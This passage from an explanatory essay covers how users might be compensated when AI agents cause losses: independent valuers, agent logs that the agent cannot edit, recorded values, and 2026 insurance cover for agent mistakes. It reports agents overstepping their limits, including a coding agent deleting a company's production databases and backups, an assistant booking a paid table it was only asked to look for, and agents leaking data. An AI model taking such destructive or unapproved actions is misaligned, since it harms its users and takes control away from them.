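An independent valuer can assess the particular loss, but is too expensive for small ones. Two hours at 150 an hour comes to 300, which is more than the damage from most misdirected emails. Hiring a valuer makes more sense when a user claims 5,000 for a leaked medical letter and the provider offers 475. The user will probably hire a valuer once in her life, while the provider may need hundreds of valuations a year, so a valuer who wants more work has a reason to please the provider. Letting a consumer body choose the valuer would help.

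Valuers can also encourage exaggeration if they tend to settle halfway between the two sides' figures. If the provider offers 400, a user who thinks she deserves 1,000 can get it by asking for 1,600. Arbitrators in American baseball salary disputes must choose one side's figure, which makes an extreme demand risky. The same rule would suit claims against an agent's provider if the user can get help choosing a reasonable figure.

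### Recording actions and values before a dispute

All of these remedies depend on knowing what the agent did. Vogel describes an exercise in which senior executives worked through a crisis at an imaginary company. The company's records weren't detailed enough to show what an agent had done, and its contracts didn't settle who was responsible for an agent's mistakes. A log that the agent can't edit would provide the missing record, as BackDrop's does in its tests.

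But a full log of an agent's work in a mailbox is a second copy of much of the mailbox, and Vo was worried about retained copies. Recording only times, recipients and file names is safer for privacy but may leave out important facts. In the earlier example, such a log would record that "scan0047" went to the wrong Anna Berg, but not that it was a medical letter. If only the provider keeps the log, the user depends on the other side for her evidence, so she should have a copy too.

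Recording values in advance protects both sides, because the agent can't talk the user down from a figure she has already given and she can't raise it after a loss. She has to spend time recording the values and updating them whenever something changes, such as when the friend who left the voice message died. A provider can still influence the figures through the defaults and price ranges on its form. Asking the user to compare losses instead of pricing them may reduce that influence, and comparisons are quicker to update.

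A claim needs both a log and a recorded value. For example, the user can use the log to prove that the agent deleted 15,000 photographs and the recorded value to show what they meant to people, but neither record is enough to establish both.

### What insurers covered in 2026

An insurer has a reason to check both the agent and the claim, because it loses money if either is worse than it assumed. In January 2026 the organisation that drafts standard policy wording for most American insurers published optional exclusions for generative AI. One of them removes cover for advertising and personal injury claims, so a company's general liability policy may no longer pay if its chatbot defames someone, according to aicentral. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) reports that some other policies now have "absolute" exclusions, which rule out cover for any AI-related mishap.

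Cyber insurance fits an agent's mistakes poorly because it usually assumes an intruder. In April a coding agent at the company PocketOS used valid credentials to delete its production databases and backups in nine seconds. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) points out that an incident with no attacker may not trigger a policy. Cyber policies that do cover AI may pay far less than the headline amount, for example $500,000 under a $5 million policy. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) reports that in August several insurers were reviewing their wording and still working out whether an autonomous system counts as an attacker.

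Specialist insurers offered more cover. In January Armilla AI (2026) raised its limit to $25 million per organisation, for claims that include agents' wrong decisions, defamation and accidental data leaks. Most of this cover is for claims by third parties, so it could pay a customer whose data the policyholder's agent had leaked, but might not pay the policyholder for her own lost correspondence. Armilla tests a client's AI models before covering them, and avoids anything related to medical diagnosis or mental health, where some of the most sensitive leaks would occur.

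The closest match to Stanton's email is a policy that the insurer Cowbell will sell to small and medium-sized American businesses from January 2027. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* says the policy is designed for AI systems that exceed their authority, act without required approval or expose data. It can cover the policyholder's own losses as well as claims by others. The examples include the costs of responding to the incident and correcting the output, as well as misdirected transactions. For the policyholder's own losses, then, it mostly pays bills, much like replacement cost, and an innocuous email that broke someone's trust would produce no bill.

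A start-up called Harbor combines insurance with monitoring. It raised $10 million to watch every agent a company runs, block bad actions and back the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Because Harbor would pay for damage it fails to stop, it has a strong reason to prevent it. But after damage has happened, Harbor would both hold the log and owe the money, so its customers would need their own copy of the log.

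Insurers also worry about many claims arriving at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims caused by one faulty model. An insurer facing that risk may limit what it pays for each event, even if each customer has declared her losses accurately.

All of these policies are for businesses, so a person who connects an assistant to her own mailbox depends mainly on its provider's terms and the law. Vogel writes that companies in California can no longer avoid civil liability by arguing that their AI acted autonomously. That helps a user show who is responsible, but she still has to prove how much she lost. This was easy for the investor Jason Yeh, who faced a $200 cancellation fee after Instinct booked a restaurant table he had only asked it to look for,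 but Stanton has no comparable receipt.
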